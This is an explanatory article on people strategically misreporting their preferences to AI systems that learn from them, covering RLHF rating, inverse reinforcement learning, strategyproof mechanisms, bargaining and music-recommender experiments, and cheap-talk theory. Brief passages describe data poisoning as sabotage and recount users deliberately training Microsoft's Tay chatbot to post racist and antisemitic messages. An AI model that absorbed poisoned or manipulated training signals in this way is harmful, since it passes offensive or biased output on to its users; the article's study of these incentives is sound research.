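# Strategic misreporting of preferences to a learning AI system

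## What is strategic misreporting, and why would anyone do it?

Many AI systems learn what to do from people. A robot observes someone performing a task, a chatbot's developer pays workers to pick the better of two answers, and a video service records what its viewers click. In each case the system (the learner) uses the behaviour of a person (the teacher) as evidence of what she wants, and acts on that evidence. Her report is any behaviour the learner uses in this way, from turning a steering wheel to giving a star rating. Strategic misreporting occurs when the teacher knows that the learner acts on her report and reports a preference she does not have, because she expects to like the result better.

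Economists and voting theorists have long studied people who misrepresent their preferences when they vote or bid to get a better outcome. Machine learning researchers who build systems that learn from people have mostly assumed that those people are sincere.

### How a learner gets preferences from people

Developers need human reports because nobody can write down a precise formula for a good answer. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers use preference data as a proxy instead.

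One family of methods learns from demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with a record of someone's behaviour and searches for a reward function which that behaviour would maximise. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) explain in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this assumes the person does the task as well as she can, as if no learner existed. Some versions of IRL allow for mistakes by assuming only that she chooses better actions more often than worse ones.

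After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer still has to turn it into a useful assistant. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the dominant technique for doing so. Raters compare or rank the model's outputs, and the developer uses their answers to fit a reward model, a second model that scores any output. The developer then trains the language model towards outputs that score well. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, add that this last step includes a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting version.

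To get from comparisons to scores, developers need a theory of how raters choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. If a rater's true reward for output A is r(A) and for output B is r(B), then

P(she prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Her probability of picking A depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With no gap she picks A half the time, with a gap of 1 in A's favor about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3 about 95%. Training sets the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. More consistent choices therefore produce larger gaps in score, so a rater who nearly always picks the formal answer looks like someone who cares a great deal about formality.

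Ratings and clicks are cruder reports. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert shows several ways of collecting them, including a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button and a ChatGPT screen that puts two answers side by side and lets the user choose. He notes that almost everyone trains on pairwise choices and keeps scores on single answers as supplementary information. Recommender systems can also use behaviour that users did not intend as feedback, such as how long they watched a clip.

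Leading models are still trained partly on human reports in 2026, although the companies disclose little about how much weight those reports carry. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that workers on data platforms help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, and adds that chats may enter training when a user presses a thumbs or feedback button or otherwise agrees. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data and user chats. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is vaguer. It mentions interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, and data that professionals create, but doesn't list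 ratings or comparisons. AI-generated data is increasingly replacing human annotation, according to the introduction to part three of Lambert's textbook on the website of its publisher, Manning.

### When the person and the learner share a payoff

Much of the theory starts from a setting in which a teacher has no reason to mislead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL); later authors also call it an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot. A parameter θ describes what the human wants. The human observes θ, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. At each step, both players see the state of the world, act, and see each other's action. They receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. Each player's payoff is the expected sum of these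 rewards, with later ones discounted.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that because both players in this game receive the same reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without either aim being written into the game. A robot with a wrong idea of θ will make choices that lower her reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that there is a best pair of strategies in which both players' behaviour depends only on the state of the world and the robot's current belief about θ. The human's actions therefore earn reward now and also shift the belief that will govern what the robot does later.

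Even here she may do something other than what she likes best at the moment. In the paper's example, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If only her own move counted, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples will infer a real preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own move and gains 4.1 on the robot's. She should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 (about 0.45) and 51/92 (about 0.55). The lower limit is where two staples followed by 90 more, worth 92(1 − θ), equal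 the 51 she gets from one of each followed by 50 of each, and the upper limit follows by symmetry. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only at exactly 0.5.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives a more everyday example. A robot knows that it may travel on the pavement and must infer from one demonstration whether it may also cross the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is only trying to reach her goal is equally likely to take either route, while a person who is teaching the robot always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed.

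Both teachers exaggerate, but neither misreports strategically in the sense that matters here. If the robot in the office were told afterwards that θ is 0.49, it would still make 50 of each, because that is best for its teacher. Her odd-looking demonstration led it to the action it would have chosen with full knowledge. Milli and Dragan make the more general point that in any game with a common payoff, if the human adjusts her behaviour to a robot that reads her literally, and the adjustment improves her result, the joint result is at least as good as before. This follows almost immediately from the definitions, because when both share one payoff, she cannot improve her result at the learner's expense.

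### Two ways the shared payoff fails

First, a learner's payoff can differ from a person's when the learner serves several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that acts for N humans, each with a private reward function. The robot maximises some aggregate of their rewards, such as the sum or the reward of whoever fares worst, while each human maximises her own. The game is then no longer fully cooperative, even though the robot is benevolent. A person who prefers her own favourite outcome to the best compromise can gain by exaggerating or misstating her preference. RLHF with many raters has this structure whenever the raters care how the model turns out and disagree about it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of raters who systematically misreport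 to amplify a bias or a narrative they favour.

The other failure can occur with only one person, because a learner may serve the aim of the company that built it. Suppose a video service's recommender maximises viewing time. A viewer enjoys an occasional angry political clip but does not want an evening of them. If she watches one to the end, the recommender will correctly infer that such clips hold her attention and will show her more. Knowing this, she may scroll past a clip she would have liked. More accurate inference does not help her, because the recommender uses what it learns for a purpose she does not share. She has a similar reason to hide her interest in a product when an online shop estimates how much each customer would pay.

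Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game with the economists' principal-agent problem, in which an employer designs incentives for an employee who has her own desires. They argue that misalignment in AI comes entirely from missing information, since a designer who knew the correct reward function could program it in. This is true when the designer wants to program the user's reward function, but not when a firm knows what its users want and earns more by giving them something else. The firm and its users are then in a general-sum game, where the players' payoffs are neither identical nor exactly opposed. The viewer and the video service both lose if she cancels her subscription, so she may still want to tell the recommender part of the truth.

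### Error and sabotage

Some false reports are slips rather than strategic misreports. Raters get tired, misread a question or click the wrong button. The Bradley-Terry-Luce formula already allows for this, since it predicts that a rater whose true gap is 1 picks the output she likes less about 27% of the time. Slips and strategic misreports differ in their cause. A slip has nothing to do with what the learner will do next, so it would occur just as often if the rater knew that the developer would throw her answer away, whereas she would then have no reason to misreport strategically.

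Strategic misreporting can be hard to detect in the data. Kleine Buening and colleagues model a strategic rater as someone who answers according to a false reward function instead of her true one. She sees the same outputs, and the same formula generates her choices, but from different rewards. Suppose her true reward for a formal answer is 1 higher than for a casual one, but she answers as if it were 3 higher. In a hundred such comparisons, she would pick the formal answer about 95 times instead of about 73. No single answer looks wrong, and most match her real preference, because she has misreported only its strength. Halpern and colleagues describe a common practice among developers of treating disagreement among raters as noise around a shared truth, which doesn't account for strategic raters like her.

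A person's "true" preferences are also hard to define. In the formal models, each teacher has one fixed reward function, and a misreport is a departure from it. Lambert objects that real preferences change during and after labelling and depend on how the question is framed. A rater who changes her answers after learning how they will be used may be manipulating the system, or she may have thought about the question properly for the first time.

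Strategic misreporting also differs from sabotage. An outsider who slips corrupted data into a training set may want only to break the model or plant a particular behaviour in it. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their work from research on that threat, in which an attacker controls some fraction of the data and the designer looks for training methods that tolerate the damage. A strategic teacher is a legitimate participant whose wishes the learner is supposed to take into account. She lies because it gets her a result she prefers, so a designer can hope to stop her by changing the rule so that lying no longer helps her, but this is of little use against someone who wants the system to fail.

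### Three users and one setting

A small example shows the incentive to misreport. Three people share an assistant that has a single setting for formality, from 0 (casual) to 10 (stiff). They want 2, 3 and 7, and each is happier the closer the setting is to her own number. The learner asks all three what they want and uses the average of their answers as the setting.

If everyone is honest, the setting is 4. The third user, who wanted 7, can report 10 instead, which raises the average to 5 and brings the setting within 2 points of what she wants instead of 3. The user who wanted 3 now finds the assistant too stiff. She would have to report −3 to pull the average back to 3, but the scale stops at 0, so she reports 0 and the setting returns to 4. The user who wanted 2 has the same reason to report 0, and when he does, the setting falls to 3.33.

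| Reports | Setting | Distance for the user who wants 2 | Distance for the user who wants 3 | Distance for the user who wants 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 7 (honest) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 0, 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 10 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 3.67 |

The process stops there because each user's report has reached an end of the scale, though the two lower users would still like the setting to fall and the third would like it to rise. Game theorists call this set of reports an equilibrium, because nobody can do better by changing only her own report. It is the only equilibrium in this example. The third user, whose exaggeration began the sequence, ends up worse off than if everyone had been honest. Returning to her true report of 7 would make her worse off still, because it would lower the setting to 2.33.

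The averaging rule is a mechanism, a rule fixed in advance that turns people's reports into an outcome. Some mechanisms also charge or pay the people who report. A mechanism is strategyproof if telling the truth is at least as good for each person as lying, whatever the others report. This is a stronger condition than equilibrium, because people don't need to guess what anyone else will do. Kleine Buening and colleagues state the same condition for RLHF, that no rater can raise her expected payoff by answering according to a false reward function, whatever the other raters answer. A single counterexample shows that a mechanism is not strategyproof, and the third user's report of 10 is one for averaging. Taking the middle report instead of the average would be strategyproof.

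Whether the misreporting harms the group depends on how one measures harm. The three distances add up to 6 under honesty and 5.33 in the equilibrium, so the group gains by that measure. Squaring the distances before adding them gives more weight to large disappointments, and that total rises from 14 to 15.33, so the group loses. The loss of information is clearer. Reports of 0, 0 and 10 suggest that two users want one extreme and the third wants the other, when two of the users are close to each other and none of them wants an extreme. Users who wanted 1, 3 and 9 would have sent the same reports, so no later analysis of the reports can recover what people wanted.

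The incentive to misreport also depends on the size of the group. With 3,000 users, one person who reports 10 when she wants 7 raises the average by a thousandth of a point. She still gains if the average is below 7, but the gain may be too small to justify the effort of working out what to report.

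## Do people change what they show a system when they know it learns from them?

To exaggerate, the user in the formality example had to notice that her report changed the setting and care enough to act on it. Researchers have tested whether real people do this, mostly by telling some participants that an AI will learn from their choices and comparing them with participants who were not told. People do change their behaviour, but it is much less clear whether they do so to get a better result for themselves, or whether what they show the system is false.

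### Bargaining games that train an AI

Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis have run a series of these experiments with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers a way to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, can accept the split or reject it, in which case neither player receives anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people tend to reject offers of less than about 30% of the total.

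In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had people recruited online play 24 rounds in which they accepted or rejected a proposed split of $10. Half the offers came from an AI and half from other people, and the participant's share ranged from $1 to $6. The researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a follow-up session. In every round, these participants also saw a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI". A control group of 103 saw neither. The training group rejected more of the unfair offers, which the researchers defined as $1 to $3, and treated fair offers much as the control group did. The reported test statistics imply that the two groups' acceptance of unfair offers differed by about 0.36 of the standard deviation between individuals. Whether an offer came from an AI or a person made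 no detectable difference.

These participants may have rejected unfair offers in order to earn more later. Their bonus was 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, and the researchers promised to raise the rate to 15% in the follow-up. If the AI had learned to offer $5 instead of $2, a participant would then earn 45 cents more in the round that counted. A second experiment, with 335 people, therefore added a group who trained an AI that only other participants would meet. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the people training an AI for themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than the control group. Both differences were also larger than in the first experiment, at about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations.

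*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with this game, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants. In all five, people who thought they were training an AI pushed it towards fair offers, whether or not they could benefit. To check whether people were just behaving better because they felt watched, the researchers removed the webcam icon from the screen, and the effect remained, according to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes similar results in another version, in which nobody in the study would ever meet the trained AI.

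Participants in these games gave up little money by rejecting unfair offers. WashU's press release *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) puts the cost at "a few bucks", but the payment rule in the 2023 study implies a few cents. Rejecting a $3 offer lost a participant 15 cents if that round was chosen for payment, and each round had a 1 in 24 chance of being chosen. Someone who rejected all twelve unfair offers earned 5 cents less on average than someone who accepted them all. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, so the effect might shrink or disappear if training an AI to be fair cost a day's wages.

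Participants returned two or three days later and played again, after the researchers told them explicitly that no AI was learning from their choices. People who had trained an AI in the first session kept playing as they had in that session, which Treiman and colleagues interpret as a new habit. Strategic reporting would not predict this, because someone who turned down $2 only to influence an AI should take the $2 once there is no AI to influence. When a developer stops collecting data, people may therefore not go back to how they behaved before the collection began.

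### Were the participants misreporting?

Kool has given two explanations of these results. He told TRIADS that participants in the first experiment realised that giving up a little money now would let them cash in next time. In the WashU release on the later paper, he said people "may not really be thinking about the future consequences" and may simply have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives.

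A follow-up separated the two explanations by changing what the AI was learning to do. In the earlier games, the AI learned to make offers, so rejecting a low offer could reflect either fairness or hard bargaining. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) instead told participants that the AI would learn to respond to offers, which they or other participants would make in a later session. A participant who wanted money for herself should now accept every offer, both to collect the money and to teach the AI to accept her own low offers later. Across three experiments, participants still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people who train an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation.

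This is good evidence that participants were not calculating how to earn the most. It is weaker evidence against deliberate teaching, because a participant who wanted the AI to reject low offers would also have rejected them.

Whether a rejection counts as a misreport depends on what the learner uses it for. Suppose a participant would accept $2 if no AI were learning from her, but refuses it when one is. If the AI is trained to find the lowest offer she will accept, her refusal is a bluff, and a profitable one if she meets that AI again. If the developer wants to know which offers people consider fair, her refusal may be the more honest answer. Treiman and colleagues did not tell participants how the AI would learn from their choices, so participants could not know which of these purposes their choices would serve.

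Treiman gave a more familiar example in a *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* article that Government Technology reprinted. People who know they are training a self-driving car might drive unusually carefully. But drivers in St. Louis often run short yellow lights, and a car that never did so might be more dangerous there. If such a driver is careful while training the car, she misrepresents how she normally drives, though she may accurately show how she wants cars to drive. Either way, an inverse reinforcement learning system that assumes she is driving normally will draw the wrong conclusion about her.

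The bargaining experiments support only the claim that telling people an AI is learning from them can change the data they produce, enough to mislead a developer who takes the data as a record of ordinary behaviour. For the participants who trained an AI for strangers, the only possible gain was the satisfaction of making it fairer. Wanting a fairer AI could still count as a preference about the learner, but it is quite different from the motive of a user who reports 10 to get 7.

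### Listeners who expect recommendations

Music listeners have a more direct reason to think ahead, since their clicks affect which songs they are recommended later. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do. The paper calls a user strategic if she adapts her behaviour to her beliefs about the algorithm to get better recommendations later. A naive user responds to each song on its own merits, so her clicks should not depend on how the algorithm works or on whether she will use it again.

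The researchers built a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs, and recruited 750 people online. They excluded people who had technical trouble, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways, which left 657. Each listened for two five-minute sessions. The player picked songs at random whatever the listener did, so differences in clicking could not come from differences in the music.

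The experiment varied two things independently. The researchers told half the participants that the player would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and told the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, they told a third of participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another third that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and the rest nothing about how it worked.

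| What participants heard | Comparison group | Likes and dislikes | Skips within 5 seconds | Other clicks on the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes matter more | No information | +2.9 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Listening time matters more | No information | −3.0 | No clear change | No clear change |
| You will get recommendations | Study of general taste | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |

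Changing a few words in what participants were told made a large difference to their behavior. Those who heard that likes mattered more liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who heard that listening time mattered more. People who expected recommendations also spent about 18% less time on each song, as if they were sorting through the music instead of enjoying it. Cen and colleagues found that expecting recommendations added 4.7 likes and dislikes among people who used music services more than once a week, but 1.5 among less frequent users. Regular listeners presumably gain more from good recommendations, so we would expect this difference if people were thinking ahead.

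Participants might instead have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people also changed behaviour their instructions did not mention. For example, the group told about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less. This reply is only partly convincing, because anyone who hears that an algorithm now relies more on listening time can infer that it relies less on likes, and a participant trying to please the researchers would adjust in the same way as a strategic one. The effect of expecting recommendations is harder to explain as obedience, because those instructions did not tell participants how to influence the algorithm. However, they may have made the task more interesting, which would also lead participants to click more.

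One result doesn't fit the strategic account well. If people adapt to the algorithm to influence future recommendations, information about how it works should have the most effect on those who expect to receive recommendations, but the researchers found no strong evidence of this. They suggest that participants already believed likes were the best way to steer an algorithm and pressed the like button more whenever they had a reason to steer. Some people may also have adapted out of habit or helpfulness.

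Another limitation is that the experiment measured how much people reported without checking their reports against their tastes. A listener who clicks "like" on twelve songs instead of six because she expects recommendations may enjoy all twelve. The experiment therefore shows that people adjust their reports to the learner, which strategic misreporting requires, but not how many of those reports were untrue.

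### What people say they do on their own platforms

False reports do appear in the survey that followed. Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. Some said they avoided "liking" a song they enjoyed because they did not want a feed full of similar ones. Treiman swipes quickly past some videos for the same reason, and this habit gave her the idea for the bargaining experiments, according to the article in Government Technology.

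Others lied to help the algorithm. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a song by the band Blink-182 and explained, "I hated that Blink 182 song, but I love Blink". Her thumbs-up misreported her opinion of the song but correctly signalled that she wanted more punk, which she had no button to say directly. She resembles the office worker who makes one staple and one paperclip to show a robot what she wants. With a better interface, she might report her preferences honestly. A better interface would not stop someone from clicking "like" on random videos to keep the platform from working out her tastes. Other participants used private browsing or kept several accounts, which withholds information without falsifying it.

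About 47% of the answers described strategic behaviour, 28% did not, and 25% were unclear. These figures are rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it labelled strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions. A single session could easily have produced 30% or 65%. The question also included examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted some people to say they engaged in it. Someone who has hidden one guilty pleasure also counts the same as someone who manages their feed every day. The survey is good evidence that a substantial number of users have tried to steer an algorithm at some time, but it is weak evidence of what fraction of ordinary clicks is strategic.

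In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Google researchers Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) expect both users and content creators to act in their own interest, but they expect creators to be more strategic and focus on them when discussing strategic behaviour. They present this as a premise for building models and did not measure it. The premise is still plausible, because a video maker's income can depend on how a recommender ranks her work, while a viewer's click usually changes only what that viewer sees next.

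Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) found some experimental support in *Opting In?* for the idea that most users do not adapt. They added a consent notice to their bargaining game to make it more like the way people ordinarily encounter AI training. Participants could agree to let their choices train an AI for future participants, and could decide whether to read about how this would work. Most agreed, and most did not read the information. Those who agreed without reading it behaved like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. Because participants chose whether to read, part of this difference may reflect the sort of person who reads such notices. In a second experiment, a detailed notice led to about the same reading time and change in behaviour as a brief one.

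This result limits how far the earlier ones apply. In the 2023 experiments, an on-screen reminder appeared in every round, so participants could hardly forget about the AI. Most people who click through a consent notice probably carry on as before. Recommender users can also learn about the algorithm by watching how their feed changes after they click, which may be why so many in the survey described steering it. A chatbot user who presses a thumbs-down button sees no such change. The developer may use her click months later to train a model that also learns from many other people.

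A determined group of users can do damage even if most users are sincere. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to learn from its conversations with people on Twitter. As Treiman and colleagues recount, users intentionally trained it to be racist, sexist and antisemitic, and it began to post offensive messages. The account was offline within 16 hours. These users clearly changed what they showed a deployed system because they knew it was learning, but it is less clear that they were misreporting their preferences. Some may have wanted a racist chatbot, while others may have wanted to embarrass Microsoft or see whether they could break its product, which is closer to sabotage.

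### Telling strategy from noise

None of these participants were rating a language model's answers. In that task, each report is a single choice between two texts, and many of the choices are probably careless, which makes strategy difficult to recognise. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, a rater whose true reward gap is 1 picks the answer she prefers 73% of the time. If she clicks at random on a fifth of the comparisons, that rate falls to about 68%. A second rater with the same true gap who deliberately answers as if it were 0.78 produces almost the same rate, so on comparisons of this kind, clicks alone are not enough to tell the two raters apart.

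A rater may also have no preference to misreport. Someone choosing between two summaries of a subject she has never thought about may make up her mind on the spot, and a different layout or mood might have reversed her choice. Lambert's objection that preferences shift during labelling supports this possibility. The bargaining game does too, because fair play persisted after participants had trained an AI, and it is hard to say whether their true preference was the one they had before the training or the one they had afterwards. If people have no settled preference, acting differently when a system learns from them does not prove that either behaviour is false.

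Asking the same question twice, with the answers in swapped positions, helps identify raters who have no preference, because they will contradict themselves about half the time or keep choosing whichever answer is on the left. A sincere rater with a preference gap of 1 between the answers will agree with herself about 61% of the time, while a rater who exaggerates that gap to 3 will agree with herself about 91% of the time. A developer who keeps only the most consistent raters will therefore remove much of the noise but keep the raters who exaggerate.

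To detect strategic reporting, a developer has to vary how the reports are used and see whether they change. The simplest test is to tell a random half of the raters that their answers will train a model and the other half that nobody will use them. A developer could easily catch exaggeration this way. Only about 40 independent answers from each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 73% and 95% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the small understatement would take about 1,500. However, raters who believe that nobody will use their answers may also stop paying attention, so a difference between the halves could reflect carelessness as well as strategy.

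A better test would have the system learn from people's answers in every condition, but change which lies benefit them. The 2025 bargaining experiments came close to this by giving participants a financial reason to accept low offers, but participants did not act on it. For a music service, researchers could tell one group that the player will give them more of whatever they like, and tell another that it will avoid repeating what they have already liked. Listeners could also choose a few songs to keep, without the system learning from their choices, as a separate measure of their tastes. Careless clicks should be about equally common in both groups, but strategic listeners would hide their favourite songs only in the second group.

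## How much can a person truthfully tell an AI that wants something else?

A person who plans her reports may still want the learner to know most of the truth, but if its aims differ from hers, there is a limit to how much she can credibly tell it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out this limit in *Strategic Information Transmission* for a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on what the sender says. The Crawford-Sobel model, as economists call it, describes cheap talk, which means messages that don't directly affect either side's payoff, don't bind anyone, and can't be checked. Here the person is the sender and the AI is the receiver.

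Suppose an employer's AI scheduler asks a worker how long her next task will take. The answer, t, lies between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for ten working days, and every value is equally likely. Only she knows t. The scheduler then allots an amount of time, y. The employer designed it to give each task exactly the time it needs, while she would like some slack, so her ideal is t + b. For both sides, the loss grows with the square of the error:

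scheduler's loss = (y − t)²

worker's loss = (y − t − b)²

Both sides know b. The model also applies to tastes. For the viewer whose video service maximises viewing time, t could be the share of angry political clips that would keep her watching longest. She wants a smaller share, so b is negative and everything below holds with the directions reversed.

### Why complete honesty breaks down

If b = 0.1, the worker wants one day more than the task needs. If the scheduler used her estimates unchanged, she would add a day to each one. The employer could have it subtract a day, but then she would add two. Different wording would not help, because if the scheduler could work out t exactly from what she says, she could gain a day by saying whatever she would have said about a task one day longer.

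She can still tell the scheduler something, because her ideal allotment and the scheduler's both increase with the length of the task. She prefers the larger of two possible allotments whenever her ideal, t + b, is above their midpoint. If she prefers it for a four-day task, she also prefers it for a five-day task. The tasks that lead to each allotment therefore form an interval, and her message conveys only which interval t is in.

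The allotments must also be at least 2b apart. If a worker's ideal lies exactly halfway between two neighbouring allotments, the lower one is the average of tasks no longer than hers, so it cannot exceed her t and is at least b below her ideal. The higher one is equally far from her ideal, so it is at least b above. Only a limited number of allotments can therefore fit between 0 and 1.

Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibrium messages take this form under fairly general assumptions. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies and repairs mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, though the theorem was correct.

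### How many intervals are possible

Suppose the worker reports which of N intervals contains t, and call the boundaries a(0) = 0, a(1), and so on up to a(N) = 1. With a squared loss, the scheduler does best by choosing the average of the values that remain possible, which is the middle of the reported interval. A worker whose t falls exactly on the boundary a(i) must be indifferent between the allotments on either side, because otherwise workers just across the boundary would switch messages. Her ideal therefore lies halfway between the two midpoints:

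a(i) + b = ½ × [(a(i−1) + a(i))/2 + (a(i) + a(i+1))/2].

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

a(i+1) = 2a(i) − a(i−1) + 4b.

Each interval is thus 4b longer than the one below it. Reports are vaguest about long tasks, because those are the ones she is tempted to claim falsely. If the first of N intervals has length L, the lengths add up to NL + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = NL + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since L must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is below 1.

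For b = 0.1, two intervals pass this test (0.4) and three fail it (1.2). The first interval has length 0.3, so the worker in effect says whether the task needs more or less than three days, and the scheduler allots 1.5 or 6.5 days. A worker with a three-day task would like four days, which is 2.5 days from either allotment. The scheduler's average loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it had no information and always allotted five days.

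| b | Most intervals possible | AI's average loss | Her average loss | Her average loss if the AI knew t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0408 | 0.0100 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.1458 | 0.0625 |

Even a small conflict removes a lot of detail. A worker who wants only a tenth of a day extra (b = 0.01) can distinguish at most seven intervals of task length, and the top one covers more than two and a half days.

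When b is 0.25 or more, she can convey nothing, even though she and the scheduler may still agree that a nine-day task should get far more time than a one-day task. Suppose b = 0.25 and the scheduler believes that she calls a task "long" if it needs more than four days. The scheduler will then allot two days to short tasks and seven to long ones, so she will say "long" for any task that needs more than two days. If the scheduler adjusts to this, it will allot one day or six, and she will say "long" for any task that needs more than one day. This continues until she calls every task "long" and the word carries no information.

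This vagueness hurts the worker too. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues explain in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (2009) that the receiver's average loss in equilibrium is the variance left in t after the message, and that the sender's is the same variance plus b². At b = 0.1 she loses 0.041 on average, but she would lose only 0.01 if the scheduler knew t. She would therefore commit to honesty before seeing the task if she could, and Goltsman and colleagues show that no other rule for choosing her messages would serve her better. Once she knows t, however, she would rather claim the extra day.

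Even this limited communication may fail. If the scheduler ignores every estimate, the worker has no reason to choose hers carefully, and if she chooses them at random, the scheduler is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) notes that one always exists, whatever the two sides' interests. At b = 0.01 there are seven equilibria, one for each number of intervals from one to seven. Sobel and Crawford show that both sides prefer the most informative one if they compare them before the worker learns t. Once she knows t, she may prefer a less informative one. With b = 0.1 and a four-day task, for example, she wants five days. A scheduler that ignored her would allot exactly five, while the two-interval equilibrium gives her 6.5.

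These figures assume that she sends a single message. According to Goltsman and colleagues, two rounds of conversation can lower the scheduler's loss at b = 0.1, but only from 0.031 to 0.030. The two sides use some of their messages to produce a chance outcome that neither controls, which makes exaggeration riskier for her. Longer exchanges matter more when the conflict is larger, since they let her convey something for values of b up to about 0.35.

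### What people do in the laboratory

*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) tested the model on UCLA students. A sender saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the number, while the sender earned most when the action exceeded the number by d. No two players met more than once. The table compares the observed correlations with those in the most informative equilibrium.

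| d | Number and message: predicted | Number and message: found | Number and action: predicted | Number and action: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

As the model predicts, messages became less informative as interests diverged. But in every game where the model rules out full honesty, senders revealed more than the equilibrium allows. This did not always help receivers. When d was 4, receivers earned 66 points on average instead of the predicted 72, while senders earned 37 instead of 29. Cai and Wang attribute the pattern to a mix of naive and more sophisticated players. Some senders always told the truth, while more sophisticated ones named the action they wanted. Some receivers believed every message, while more sophisticated ones subtracted d from it.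 Players showed no clear sign of moving towards equilibrium, even over 31 rounds.

In equilibrium, a sender cannot shift the receiver's average action in her favour. At b = 0.1, the scheduler's two allotments average five days when weighted by how often it makes them, the same as if the sender had said nothing. *A Laboratory Test of the No-Policy-Bias Implication of the Crawford-Sobel Game* reanalyses Cai and Wang's data and finds that senders did shift the average action in every version of the experiment. A trusting receiver can therefore lose in a way that is impossible in equilibrium.

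Senders in laboratory experiments might reveal too much because they have to send a number, which makes it awkward to be vague. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, tested this with 74 participants, about half of whom could write free text instead of sending a number. They expected free text to bring people closer to equilibrium, but it moved them further away. The correlation between the hidden number and the receiver's action was 0.64 with free text and 0.47 with numbers. Free text also raised earnings, mostly for senders in the game with the larger conflict. The comparison is rough, with only three sessions per condition, but it gives no reason to think that people would be vaguer with a chatbot than with a rating scale.

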